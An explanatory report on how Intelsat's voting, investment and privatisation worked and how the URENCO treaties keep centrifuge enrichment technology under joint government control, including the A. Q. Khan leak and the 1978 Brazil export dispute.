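Under the 1971 rules, a Signatory's investment share was its percentage of all use of the satellites, calculated from measured traffic. Earlier quotas had been based on a forecast. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives the example of a member with a quota of 3 per cent that accounted for 4 per cent of the use. Its share would rise to 4 per cent.

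This also made the system fairer to heavy users. Suppose customers paid $100 million in a year, of which $30 million covered running costs and $70 million went to investors. The member with 4 per cent of the use would pay $4 million. It would get back $2.1 million with its old quota of 3 per cent, but $2.8 million with an investment share of 4 per cent, which equals the part of its payments that went to investors. In return, it had to supply more of the capital.

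When investment matches use, Signatories also have less reason to argue about prices, because if the charge goes up, each pays more as a customer and receives correspondingly more as an investor. If the two differ, Signatories that use little but have invested a lot will want high prices, and heavy users with small investments will want low ones.

Signatories' shares never perfectly matched their use of the satellites. Even a Signatory that did not use them had to hold at least 0.05 per cent, and Signatories could receive larger or smaller shares than their traffic implied.

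### Counting a vote

A Signatory could appoint its own Governor if its investment share reached a minimum that the Meeting of Signatories set each year. Smaller Signatories could combine their shares to reach the minimum and share a Governor. Groups of at least five Signatories from the same region could also have a Governor, however little they had invested, with a limit of two such Governors per region and five in all. Shortly before privatisation, SpaceNews counted 27 Governors. Brazil, Portugal and Uruguay shared one of them.

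A Governor's voting participation started from the investment share of the Signatory or group that the Governor represented. According to JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the treaty's rules for the board, only some uses of the satellites counted towards the vote. International calls and broadcasts counted, as did domestic links across the sea or another country's territory, but ordinary domestic traffic generally did not. A country that rented satellite capacity mainly to connect its own cities could therefore have a large investment and comparatively few votes.

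The treaty then limited the largest Governor to 40 per cent of the total voting participation on the board. The other Governors shared any excess equally. On a board of 27 where the largest Governor was entitled to 52 per cent, that Governor would cast 40 per cent, and the other 26 would split the remaining 12 percentage points, gaining about 0.46 each.

| Governor | Entitled to | Casts |
|---|---|---|
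| The largest | 52.00 | 40.00 |
| A large investor | 10.00 | 10.46 |
| A small investor | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| A group of five at the minimum share | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Equal division helps small investors most. The large investor in this example gains less than 5 per cent in voting weight, while the votes of the group of five almost triple. The limit applied only to votes, so the largest Signatory still had to supply capital in proportion to its full investment share.

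The board, like the interim committee, first had to seek unanimity. If that failed, an important measure could be approved either by at least four Governors with two-thirds of the total votes, or by all but three Governors (24 on a board of 27), however few votes they had.

The largest Governor, with 40 per cent, could always block a measure under the first method, because the others had only 60 per cent between them. To block it under the second method as well, the largest Governor needed three allies. With two allies, 24 of the 27 Governors could still vote in favour, which was enough to pass the measure, but with three only 23 could, and it failed.

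Four opponents could block a decision only if they also held more than a third of the votes. Otherwise, the remaining Governors could approve it by the first method. Because the treaty counted approvals against the full board, abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting no.

To pass a measure over the objections of many small investors, the largest Governor needed at least three partners with 26.7 per cent of the vote between them, which was possible only with other substantial investors. Because votes were counted both by investment and by head, neither the largest investor nor a large group of very small ones could control the board.

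The treaty also made it hard for the largest investor to block business by not attending, because a meeting was valid if all but three Governors were present, however many votes they held. On procedural questions each Governor had one vote and a simple majority decided. The chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural, and two-thirds of the Governors voting could overrule the chairman.

### How often did they vote?

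Most of the interim committee's decisions were unanimous, according to MacAskill and Hadshar. They give no count, so we cannot tell from this how many proposals went to a vote or how long agreement took. They also do not report how often the permanent board voted.

The voting rules could influence even unanimous decisions. Members of the interim committee knew that after sixty days Comsat might need only 8.5 more votes, which gave a reluctant European government a reason to settle early and ask for something in return. Comsat, in turn, had a reason to change or drop a proposal if it could not find 12.5 more votes. The minutes would show a unanimous decision whether the smaller members or Comsat had given way.

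## Did Intelsat work, and why was it privatised?

Intelsat built the system its founders wanted, beginning with a satellite nicknamed Early Bird in 1965 and reaching every inhabited continent by 1969. Membership rose from eleven states in August 1964 to 85 under the definitive agreements and 148 in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). Joining was voluntary, so this growth suggests that most governments found the terms acceptable. Galloway (1996), in *Privatizing an International Cooperative?*, called Intelsat "a great success", though he thought it would have to restructure to meet new competition.

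The returns to investors are less informative. Intelsat's charges included a return for investors, and most customers had no other supplier, so it could earn its target return whether or not it kept costs down. Prices are hard to judge too. Intelsat's charge for a telephone circuit fell over the years, but each generation of satellites also carried many more calls than the last. Nobody else ran a global system in the 1970s, so we cannot tell whether a rival would have charged less.

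### What American rockets and the monopoly contributed

Intelsat contributed little to the launch of the Early Bird satellite, which Comsat had already ordered on its own. Using American rockets, Comsat could probably have opened a transatlantic service by making agreements with only the few countries at the other end.

The organisation contributed more to the system's global reach. A geostationary satellite needs a position above the equator and radio frequencies that do not interfere with neighbouring satellites, and governments register both with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. According to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025*, Intelsat spent considerable effort securing its positions, and all its members let it take priority over their own national and regional satellite systems. ITSO is the intergovernmental body that remained after privatisation, so it has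 an interest in stressing this. Still, so many governments would probably not have given the same priority to an American company in which they had no share.

Members also protected Intelsat from competition. As Hecker told Congress, they founded it as an international monopoly, although they allowed domestic satellites and some others under certain conditions. Under the 1971 treaty, a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the other members first, partly to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat. The Assembly could only make recommendations on these plans. But most of the Signatories were state telephone companies that had invested in Intelsat, so few of their governments had much reason to support a competitor. During the 1970s and early 1980s, Intelsat was the only wholesaler of international telephone and television links that could reach the whole world.

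The founders had a sensible reason for this protection, because a global satellite system was expensive and might have failed. The protection also supported the rule that all users paid the same rate for the same type of service. A competitor would have gone after the busiest routes, leaving Intelsat to serve the quiet ones with less money. But customers had no alternative to Intelsat. In *Lost in Space*, Hahn and Kroszner compared Intelsat in 1990 to AT&T when it was a near-monopoly, and argued that international satellite services suffered from the lack of competition.

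### How Intelsat lost its protection

By the early 1980s, demand for international communications was growing, satellite equipment was becoming cheaper, and some companies that already ran domestic satellites wanted to expand abroad. The United States had done the most to create Intelsat's monopoly, but in 1984 President Reagan determined that competing international systems were required in the national interest. This let American customers buy from other suppliers. PanAmSat, an American company, began launching satellites in 1988 to build a global system, and within a decade Intelsat had several global competitors.

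The United States opened the market in stages. At first it largely kept the new American satellite companies out of international telephone service, which they could have sold to many of the same customers as Intelsat. Telephone competition came from undersea fibre-optic cables instead. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) found that Intelsat's position varied a great deal between markets.

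| Market in 1996 | Competition facing Intelsat |
|---|---|
| International telephone calls | Mainly fibre-optic cables |
| Regional television | American satellite companies and other international, regional and domestic systems |
| Television across oceans | Limited; Intelsat remained dominant |

A cable carries a very large number of calls, but only between the places where it comes ashore, whereas a satellite can serve any country with a ground station. Cables therefore threatened Intelsat most on the busy routes between rich countries, and much less in poor or remote countries. Intelsat kept its lead in transoceanic television because it had a large network, plenty of capacity and access to many national markets.

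This makes it harder to blame Intelsat's decline on its organisation. Faster decisions might have helped it win television customers from PanAmSat, but they would not have made calls between London and New York as cheap to carry by satellite as by fibre cable.

### What the competitors complained about

Private satellite companies objected to the privileges Intelsat had as an intergovernmental organisation, especially its tax exemption and its immunity from many lawsuits. The OECD reported in 1996 that 45 of Intelsat's member countries entitled it to privileges, including immunity from competition law. Competitors therefore could not sue Intelsat in those countries for abusing its dominance.

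The companies also complained that some of Intelsat's owners regulated its competitors. In many countries, the telephone authority that had invested in Intelsat also decided which foreign satellites could serve the country. According to Hecker, the competitors feared these authorities would favour Intelsat because they owned part of it.

The ownership stake by itself was probably a weak motive for keeping competitors out. Suppose a Signatory with a 2 per cent investment share let a competitor take $1 million of business a year from Intelsat. Intelsat's satellites were already in orbit, so it would save very little by losing the business. Its investors would together be nearly $1 million a year worse off, but the Signatory would bear only about $20,000 of that. The Signatory had more to lose at home, where it sold satellite links and other services to broadcasters and businesses that a foreign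 competitor might supply directly. It would have had that reason to keep PanAmSat out even if it had owned no part of Intelsat.

What happened after privatisation supports this. Between February and June 2004, GAO interviewed government officials, five satellite companies, and six scholars and lawyers. Most of the companies and experts thought that foreign markets had become easier to enter, but few credited the American law that had required Intelsat's privatisation. They pointed instead to World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements and to the sale of state telephone companies in many countries. Some companies still reported difficulties, which they attributed to slow approval procedures, controls on content, old business relationships with Intelsat and governments that favoured domestic satellites. Most of these obstacles did not depend on Intelsat's legal privileges. The group of interviewees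 was small, but several of them competed with Intelsat and so had reason to blame it, which makes their answers more convincing.

### What Intelsat's own members complained about

Many Signatories thought Intelsat's status was a handicap, and GAO recorded two reasons in its October 1996 report. Intelsat had to serve every country at non-discriminatory prices, and its intergovernmental structure made it hard to compete in a fast-changing market.

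These two reasons have different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Suppose capacity costs $60 a unit on a busy route, where the satellite is nearly full, and $140 on a quiet one. If Intelsat sells equal amounts on both, it can charge everyone $100 and break even. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge $80 and make a profit. Intelsat must then either lose the busy route or cut its price to $80 everywhere and lose $20 on the average unit. It would face the same choice even if its board made decisions faster. Only a change in the pricing rule, or in the duty to serve quiet routes, would help.

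The complaint about slow procedure is plausible, because Intelsat had a board of more than twenty Governors and many of the Signatories behind them were government bodies. But there is little evidence for it. Hecker reported it as the opinion of people at Intelsat, without naming a satellite that Intelsat ordered too late or a customer it lost while waiting for a vote. These people also had a financial reason to argue that the old structure no longer worked, because privatisation would turn the Signatories' investments into shares that they could eventually sell.

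The best-documented delay is in the reform of Intelsat. By July 1996 members were considering several plans. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) describes a proposal for a new company in which the existing Signatories could hold at most 20 per cent, so that they would have little influence over it. A group of American satellite companies wanted two new private companies and a smaller parent organisation. Testifying to Congress for the US Commerce Department in 1997 (*International Satellite Communications and the International Satellite Organizations, INTELSAT and Inmarsat*), Gleason admitted that the negotiations "have not moved swiftly or smoothly". Gleason explained that many participants had monopolies at home and that some liked things as they were.

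Intelsat announced its decision to become a private company in 1999 and completed the transfer in 2001, five years after the 1996 proposals and seventeen after Reagan's determination. This was slow, but the members were deciding whether to give up their joint ownership, which is much harder than deciding whether to buy a satellite. An ordinary company can also take years over a merger or a sale when its main shareholders disagree.

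### The 1999 decision and the ORBIT Act

Privatisation went further than most people had expected. In October 1996, GAO thought members were unlikely to abolish the intergovernmental organisations, because such proposals lacked support, and more likely to create one or more private affiliates. Intelsat did this in 1998, when it moved some of its satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies. A year later it decided to privatise almost everything else.

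By then, competitors had more satellites in orbit, and governments had committed at the WTO to opening their telecommunications markets. Many governments were also selling their telephone companies, and a Signatory with private shareholders has less interest in belonging to an intergovernmental body than a government ministry does. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most.

Congress passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act, in March 2000. It came after Intelsat's announcement, so it cannot have caused the decision, though Intelsat's members knew that the American government wanted privatisation. The Act mainly set the terms:

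- Intelsat had to become a profit-making company with shares, and offer them to the public.
- Most of its directors had to be independent of the former Signatories.
- It had to give up all the privileges that it had received from governments.

The United States did not have enough votes at Intelsat to impose these terms, so Congress used licences instead. Intelsat needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, to serve customers in the United States. The Act required the FCC to consider whether the privatisation met the Act's conditions before granting the licences. One member could dictate terms to an organisation of 148 countries because it controlled access to a market that the organisation needed. The other members had bargained for years over limits on American voting power, but those limits did not protect them from this.

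On 18 July 2001 Intelsat moved virtually all its financial assets and liabilities to Intelsat, Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda. A subsidiary in the United States held the American licences, and the Signatories received shares in proportion to their investments. The FCC had decided two months earlier that the privatisation plan met the Act's requirements.

The public share offering never took place. The FCC had made the licences conditional on it, and by 2004 the deadline was June 2005. But in August 2004 Intelsat's board approved a sale to four private investors, and in October Congress changed the law so that Intelsat could skip the offering if the former Signatories' ownership had fallen substantially. The sale closed on 28 January 2005. The telephone companies that had owned Intelsat since 1964 had sold their shares within four years of privatisation.

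Intelsat was not financially secure under private ownership. It filed for bankruptcy in the United States in 2020 and emerged in February 2022, owned by a group of its former creditors. According to Intelsat, it had by then committed to a deal that would let these owners cash in their investment within five years. SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, agreed in April 2024 to buy the business for $3.1 billion in cash plus a share of any later sales of radio spectrum, and completed the purchase on 17 July 2025.

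### Who looks after the public purpose?

Governments did not want a private Intelsat to drop its poorer customers, so they kept the treaty organisation under a new name, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO). ITSO owns no satellites, but it checks that the company keeps three promises: to maintain worldwide connections and coverage, to give all customers non-discriminatory access, and to serve "lifeline" customers, who are in countries that have low incomes or few telephone facilities and that depend heavily on Intelsat.

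A contract called the Public Services Agreement sets out these duties. ITSO says Intelsat accepted them in return for the satellites and the right to use the orbital positions that governments had obtained together. The United States and Britain hold the registrations for those positions and license them to the company. Under an amendment that took effect in 2017, other operators can use the positions if Intelsat goes bankrupt or leaves them unused, provided they accept the same duties.

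The governments also made the company pay for its own supervision, so membership of ITSO costs a government nothing. A fund set up at privatisation covered the first twelve years. After that, the company had to agree on funding with ITSO's Director General in good-faith negotiations. This worked until 2019, when ITSO was receiving about $1.8 million a year. That July, Intelsat cut the funding drastically without ITSO's agreement, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), the Director General's report on funding.

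ITSO began arbitration over the money and information it needed to do its job. The case used up ITSO's entire contingency fund, and Intelsat's bankruptcy then suspended the proceedings. ITSO survived on a series of short-term settlements and about $111,000 in voluntary payments from some of its members. In July 2025, shortly before the sale to SES, Intelsat offered $999,000 for the coming year, although ITSO's governments had approved a budget of $1.355 million. Intelsat also missed the first payment, and ITSO had to postpone staff salaries, according to ITSO's *AP 41 WG Meeting 5 Final Report* (2026).

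These accounts come from ITSO, which was a party to the dispute. Even so, the sums were tiny for a business that SES bought for $3.1 billion, and for ITSO's member governments. Split equally among the 149 members, the whole budget would have cost each about $9,100 a year. The members did not free ITSO from depending on the company it supervised, though they could easily have done so.

Supervision also suffered. Intelsat no longer supplied all the information it had agreed to provide, and ITSO, the body responsible for checking, concluded that it could not tell whether the company had fully met its public duties in 2025. This does not show that Intelsat had abandoned its poorer customers.

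The Public Services Agreement gives ITSO few means of enforcing its demands. In ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025), the Director General listed funding, information, dispute resolution and penalties among the agreement's weaknesses, and noted that the separate contract for lifeline customers was no longer in force. The bankruptcy had exposed another risk, because American law lets a bankrupt company reject some contracts that both sides still have to perform. If a court treated the agreement as one of these, the company could escape its duties and keep the satellites. ITSO's working group therefore wanted a document explaining why the agreement should never count as such a contract.

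Relations have improved since SES took over. The FCC confirmed in July 2025 that the purchase left the public duties unchanged, although three months later ITSO was still seeking a similar confirmation from Britain. On 8 December 2025 SES agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year for the 2026 to 2028 financial years. ITSO called this a major improvement, but the payments will not rise with inflation and the agreement does not refill the contingency fund. If ITSO had to take SES to arbitration, it would again have to find the money.

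ITSO and SES have not yet settled what information SES must supply. SES runs a much larger business than Intelsat did in 2001, with satellites in several kinds of orbit, so the old reporting rules fit it badly. ITSO's Director General advised the governments in February to let the new relationship develop before proposing changes to the agreement (*Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo*, 2026). SES would have to consent to any amendment, and she saw no strong reason for it to consider one, because the existing agreement had passed to it automatically.

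ITSO's Assembly met in Washington from 30 September to 2 October 2026, according to Trend's *Azerbaijan re-elected to ITSO Advisory Committee* (2026). ITSO's *AP 42 1E Tentative Agenda* (2025) included possible revisions to the agreement with SES, a model agreement for other operators, and a legal opinion on why a bankrupt company could not reject the existing agreement. The governments can approve or refuse an amendment, but they can no longer impose one on SES, which now runs the satellites they once owned.

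## How does URENCO keep enrichment technology under government control?

The governments behind URENCO can give the company binding orders, and it may not send its technology abroad unless all of them agree. These powers are much stronger than those Intelsat's members kept after its privatisation. The governments wanted them because reactor fuel needs fairly little further enrichment to become bomb material.

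Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and the gas nearer the centre contains a little more uranium-235. Each centrifuge has only a small effect, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn.

Most power stations use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs generally need about 90 per cent. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done roughly three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material, because enriching uranium to 4 per cent removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. Getting a kilogram of uranium-235 takes about 140 kilograms of natural uranium but only 25 kilograms of 4 per cent fuel.

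The governments had to control both what URENCO's plants produced and who learned to build its centrifuges. Knowledge is harder to control than uranium, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot easily tell whether someone has copied a drawing.

### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges for some years when they agreed to work together, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1969). They signed the treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. Its text, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), committed them to promoting joint companies that would build and run enrichment plants commercially, and barred them from exploiting centrifuges commercially in any other way. A government that wanted to start its own commercial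 research programme first had to offer the work to the joint companies, which had four months to accept.

The Joint Committee supervises all this. Each government has one representative with one vote, every decision must be unanimous, and the chair rotates each year. The committee can issue directives, which the company must carry out. In *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain that URENCO's board runs the business under British law but needs the committee's approval on matters the treaty assigns to the committee.

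| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Sending centrifuge information, equipment or materials outside the three countries | Joint Committee |
| Licensing the technology for use abroad | Joint Committee |
| Secrecy rules and safeguards | Joint Committee |
| The company's founding documents and any change in its composition | Joint Committee |
| Where to build major plants | Joint Committee, on the company's proposal |
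| Agreements to work with another country | The three governments, on the committee's advice |
| Finding customers, setting prices and running the plants | URENCO's board and managers |

The power over exports covers materials processed under the collaboration as well as equipment, so as worded it extends to enriched uranium that URENCO sells to a power station in another country. A single government can stop the delivery even after URENCO has agreed a price with the customer.

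The Almelo governments wanted each member to have a veto, whereas Intelsat's founders had looked for voting rules that could overcome a reluctant member. A veto keeps the technology within the member countries when their governments disagree, but it also lets one government block a stricter security rule. The treaty partly makes up for this by requiring each country to protect shared secrets as carefully as its own secrets of the same grade, and never below an agreed minimum.

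The governments also promised to keep the technology peaceful. They may not let it help anyone get nuclear weapons in a state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which included West Germany and the Netherlands themselves. All the governments must also ensure that the joint companies do not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives.

These promises left Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, somewhat freer than its partners. It could use German and Dutch technology only for the joint work, but the treaty did not expressly stop it from using its own centrifuge research in its weapons programme. The production ban applies only to uranium for explosives, so its wording does not cover highly enriched fuel for submarine reactors.

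The treaty relies on safeguards to check these promises, mainly a system of accounting for nuclear material to show that nobody has diverted it. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, covered the German and Dutch plants. Britain, which did not yet belong to Euratom, used its own accounting system. Any duties a country owed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also applied. The governments can take disputes over the treaty to arbitration, unless one of them objects on security grounds.

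A government could not give notice to leave during the treaty's first ten years, and after that it had to give a year's notice. A government that leaves is still bound by the articles on classified information, peaceful use and safeguards until the governments agree on replacements.

### Sharing the machines but not the designs

URENCO later wanted to build a plant in the United States with American partners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, would not license one without information about the machines, much of which was classified. So in April 1990 the three governments and the United States made a short agreement, reproduced in the UK government's *Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (1990). The agreement let URENCO share what the licence application required, for peaceful purposes only. Classified papers travelled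 to the Commission by diplomatic bag, and the Americans could not lower the papers' secrecy grading without European consent.

That agreement lasted only a year. The permanent one, the Treaty of Washington, followed on 24 July 1992 and took effect on 1 February 1995, according to the UK government (2018). The governments wanted the plant to enrich uranium "for peaceful non-explosive purposes only", according to the preamble in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012). This seems stricter than the Almelo ban, because it would also exclude submarine fuel, which is not an explosive but has a military use. The governments put both treaties in place in less than five years, but URENCO's plant in New Mexico did not open until 2010, twenty years after the first agreement.

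France was a more awkward partner because its nuclear company, Areva, wanted URENCO's centrifuges to replace a plant that used an older enrichment process, but also meant to go on competing with URENCO for customers. Licensing the centrifuges to Areva would have given another company the secret designs, so URENCO moved its centrifuge know-how into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva took half the shares. ETC designs and makes the machines, and its two owners use them under licence.

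The four governments supervise ETC under the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed in July 2005. Its text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). A Quadripartite Committee, which must also be unanimous, decides on technology transfers, secrecy and changes in the control of ETC. The governments must ensure that owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information. To preserve competition, the European Commission insisted that ETC's owners, URENCO and Areva, give its managers no commercial data.

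The Dutch parliament was wary of the treaty. Hibbs and Rengifo report that it debated the treaty for two years, while Britain and Germany ratified quickly. The treaty entered into force on 1 July 2006, only a year after it was signed, so much of the debate must have taken place before the signing.

Hibbs and Rengifo describe all the European and American plants with ETC machines as "black boxes". In principle, even the company that runs the plant has no access to the technology inside the machines, but some people need to know more, including regulators who judge whether the plant is safe and workers who assemble the centrifuges on site. In the United States, ETC gave some classified design information to a small number of people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and URENCO's American subsidiary.

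A country that hosts such a plant gets enriched uranium produced on its territory, but it cannot expand its enrichment industry alone. It has to buy more machines from ETC, and its own engineering firms cannot learn from the plant how to make them. The Treaty of Paris sets out these limits for the United States, which signed it with the four European governments in February 2011 so that Areva could build there too. Under the text in the UK government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), centrifuge technology may leave the United States only to return to the European side it came from. The main restrictions continue after the treaty ends and normally apply for as long as the technology or equipment remains in the United States.

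The host has secrets of its own to protect, which complicates the arrangement. American law can treat operating data from the plant as Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear secrets, even though the machines are European. The treaty therefore includes a procedure for letting the Europeans see how their own machines are performing:

1. The European side writes a guide to the classified data it expects, based on its experience at other plants.
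2. An American citizen working for the plant compares the data with the guide before anyone sends it to Europe.
3. If something looks unfamiliar, the American government consults the Europeans, without showing them the data, so that they can try to prove they already know it.
4. If they cannot, the Americans withhold it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also audits a random sample of what has gone to Europe. The Europeans therefore receive only information they already know. This checking takes a lot of work to prevent what the treaty calls a remote possibility, but without it the plant's suppliers could have lost access to information about their own equipment.

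France and the United States had both been nuclear powers for decades and had little reason to steal a centrifuge for a bomb, so their compliance does not show that the arrangement would hold in a country that wanted its first bomb. Because the machines stand on the host's territory, the suppliers could not stop a government prepared to break the treaty from taking them apart, though they could refuse to send more machines or spare parts.

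### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

Within about five years of the treaty's signing at Almelo, a Pakistani metallurgist had taken centrifuge secrets out of the Netherlands. Two days before the signing, a British minister had told Parliament that the treaty's "stringent security and safeguarding arrangements" should allay concern (Hansard (1970)).

Abdul Qadeer Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm, according to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, from the Dutch nuclear power archive Kernenergie in Nederland. FDO belonged to the industrial group VMF/Stork and was a contractor on the Dutch side of the URENCO project. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP who raised the case in the House of Commons in December 1979, stressed that URENCO had never employed Khan directly. Dalyell was unsure whether FDO or the Dutch security service had vetted Khan, and asked whether Khan had got into the Almelo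 plant for ten days simply because he was supposed to know something about hydrogen corrosion (Hansard (1979)).

Centrifuge secrets had been shared with a subcontractor, FDO, which chose its own staff, so Khan could reach them without URENCO deciding to hire him. Dalyell thought that what Khan learned about suppliers might matter even more than the theory, because Pakistan had little industry and needed to know where to buy the parts it could not make. According to *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague, the Dutch government's report to its parliament mentioned the export of 6,500 special hard tubes. FDO itself did business with Pakistan. *WOB*, by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, lists a summary of FDO's deals among the papers released by the Dutch authorities.

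Dalyell accused people in responsible positions in the Netherlands of knowing about the breach for four years without telling Britain or West Germany, though he added that they might not have been in the government. When asked for an explanation in January 1980, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard (1980)). Frits Veerman had tried to warn them in the 1970s and lost his job, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) by the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), which was still asking why the secret services had let Khan go and whether the CIA had influenced them.

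The Joint Committee asked URENCO in June 1979 to review its security. In September the committee concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle but that the partners needed to apply them more thoroughly. It agreed to monitor how they did so more closely, with regular reports from the security authorities of all three countries. The committee did not yet have the Dutch report on Khan when it reached these conclusions, so it did not know how he had got past the rules.

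The Dutch officials finished that report in October 1979, and their parliament received an edited version the following February. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the edited version left out the original's statement that Khan had obtained parts of the 4M centrifuge technology, which was then very advanced. The investigative radio programme Argos revealed the omission in 2005. The ministries published the original on 22 December that year, at parliament's request (openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*).

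Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan in February 1981. They issued no arrest warrant, because they could not have had him extradited. In February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993.

### Did sharing the technology cause the leak?

The partnership itself was arguably a security risk, because the three countries had agreed to combine their research and a leak in one could expose the work of the others. Britain and West Germany also had to rely on the Dutch to tell them about a leak in the Netherlands. Dalyell argued that if the Dutch had done so promptly, British officials might have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted the specialised electrical equipment allegedly supplied by a firm in Swindon, and might have controlled its export earlier.

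However, the contractor, FDO, and the Dutch authorities explain how Khan got in better than joint ownership does. The Netherlands was developing centrifuges before the treaty, and a purely Dutch project could also have hired FDO, which could have hired Khan. The treaty made each government's own security agency responsible for protecting secrets on its territory. The Joint Committee's veto did not help because it applied only to proposals submitted to the committee, and Khan stole the technology.

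The partnership still bears some of the blame for how slowly everyone reacted. An annex to the Almelo treaty required a country to report a loss of shared secrets, or a reasonable suspicion of one, "without delay". But only the country where the loss occurred could investigate it, so the other two could hardly enforce the duty to report without knowing that anything had happened.

Hibbs and Rengifo report that Iraqi agents, like Khan, stole the technology, and they date the Pakistani and Iraqi thefts to the 1970s and 1980s. It is therefore hard to blame the whole problem on one careless Dutch firm. By the mid-1990s the partners shared a data protection system, which their counterintelligence services and police supported.

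The Treaty of Cardiff closed some of the remaining gaps. A country that loses classified information must now promptly tell the Quadripartite Committee and the other three governments' security agencies, and later report what its investigation found and what it has done to prevent another loss. The treaty also bars anyone who is not a citizen of one of the four countries from information graded Confidential or above, unless the committee agrees. A contractor would therefore need the consent of four governments to show such papers to a Pakistani metallurgist, but the rule relies on the contractor to ask.

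## How did URENCO become one company, and what can its owners block?

For more than twenty years after the Treaty of Almelo, URENCO was mainly a joint sales office. The three governments supervised the technology together, but national companies ran the enrichment plants, which URENCO did not own until August 1993.

### Three national companies

*URENCO 1970‒2020*, a history by Dirk Bannink for the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power, describes the original arrangement. Dutch, West German and British partners each held a third of two joint companies. URENCO sold enrichment to power stations, and Centec coordinated centrifuge research. The Dutch partner was Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), in which the state held 55 per cent and firms including Philips and Shell held the rest. The West German partner was a company called Uranit. Britain took part through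 its atomic energy authority, and from 1971 through British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which the authority owned.

The national companies began work before the treaty was in force. The site at Almelo changed hands in March 1969, the day after ministers reached an outline agreement in London. A Dutch pilot plant was running there by November 1970, eight months before the treaty took effect. West Germany's pilot plant followed in 1972. It was also at Almelo, probably because of postwar restrictions on German nuclear work or the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

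The partners also had rival centrifuges. A Dutch test installation of 70 machines imploded in December 1968, and the Dutch kept the accident secret while they negotiated with Britain and West Germany. In 1973 Centec's evaluation committee rejected the Dutch design, and Almelo went on with a German one. This was a hard decision for a joint body to make within three years of the treaty, because the rejected machine belonged to UCN, which owned a third of Centec. A council of governments might have continued every design so that no country lost.

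The first commercial plants opened in 1977, at Capenhurst in England on 15 September and at Almelo on 25 October. They were still largely national. According to Amandla (1978), a Dutch campaign magazine, BNFL ran Capenhurst, UCN and Uranit shared Almelo, and orders from British power companies generally went to Capenhurst.

### The uranium for Brazil

URENCO's most contentious early customer was Brazil, a military dictatorship that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. URENCO had a contract to supply fuel for two Brazilian reactors from 1981. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which Brazil might later extract from the used fuel. The Dutch government therefore wanted strict rules on how Brazil stored the plutonium.

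The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* of 7 February 1978 reported that the Dutch government had given way to its partners in December. It accepted that Brazil would store plutonium under International Atomic Energy Agency rules if such rules existed by 1985, when the fuel would be due for reprocessing. Otherwise, the partners and Brazil would agree on another arrangement. The Dutch parliament rejected this compromise. It approved a larger plant at Almelo, but demanded that Brazil accept firmer rules by 1981 and that new customers put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

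The Dutch had the right to veto the export to Brazil, but using it might have ended the partnership. The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil on their own if the dispute continued. It also thought the two countries could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch parliament had refused to enlarge the Almelo plant. Some West German businessmen were disappointed that parliament had agreed, because they wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, just across the border. The Dutch government wanted to stay in URENCO partly to keep some influence over its partners' nuclear exports.

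The public dispute grew after the vote. On 4 March at least 45,000 people demonstrated in Almelo against the expansion, many of them because of Brazil. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament on 20 March that the safeguards were adequate and Britain saw no need for a veto, as Hansard (1978) records.

The Dutch and Brazilian governments settled the matter on 1 September 1978 in an exchange of letters that took effect the same day (Dutch government treaty database, *Exchange of Letters between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*). Three days later the Dutch agreed further terms with West Germany (Tractatenblad, *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering*, 1978). Brazil needed West German consent to re-export the uranium, and West Germany promised to get Dutch agreement before consenting. A 1976 safeguards agreement would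 cover the uranium and any nuclear material made from it, including plutonium.

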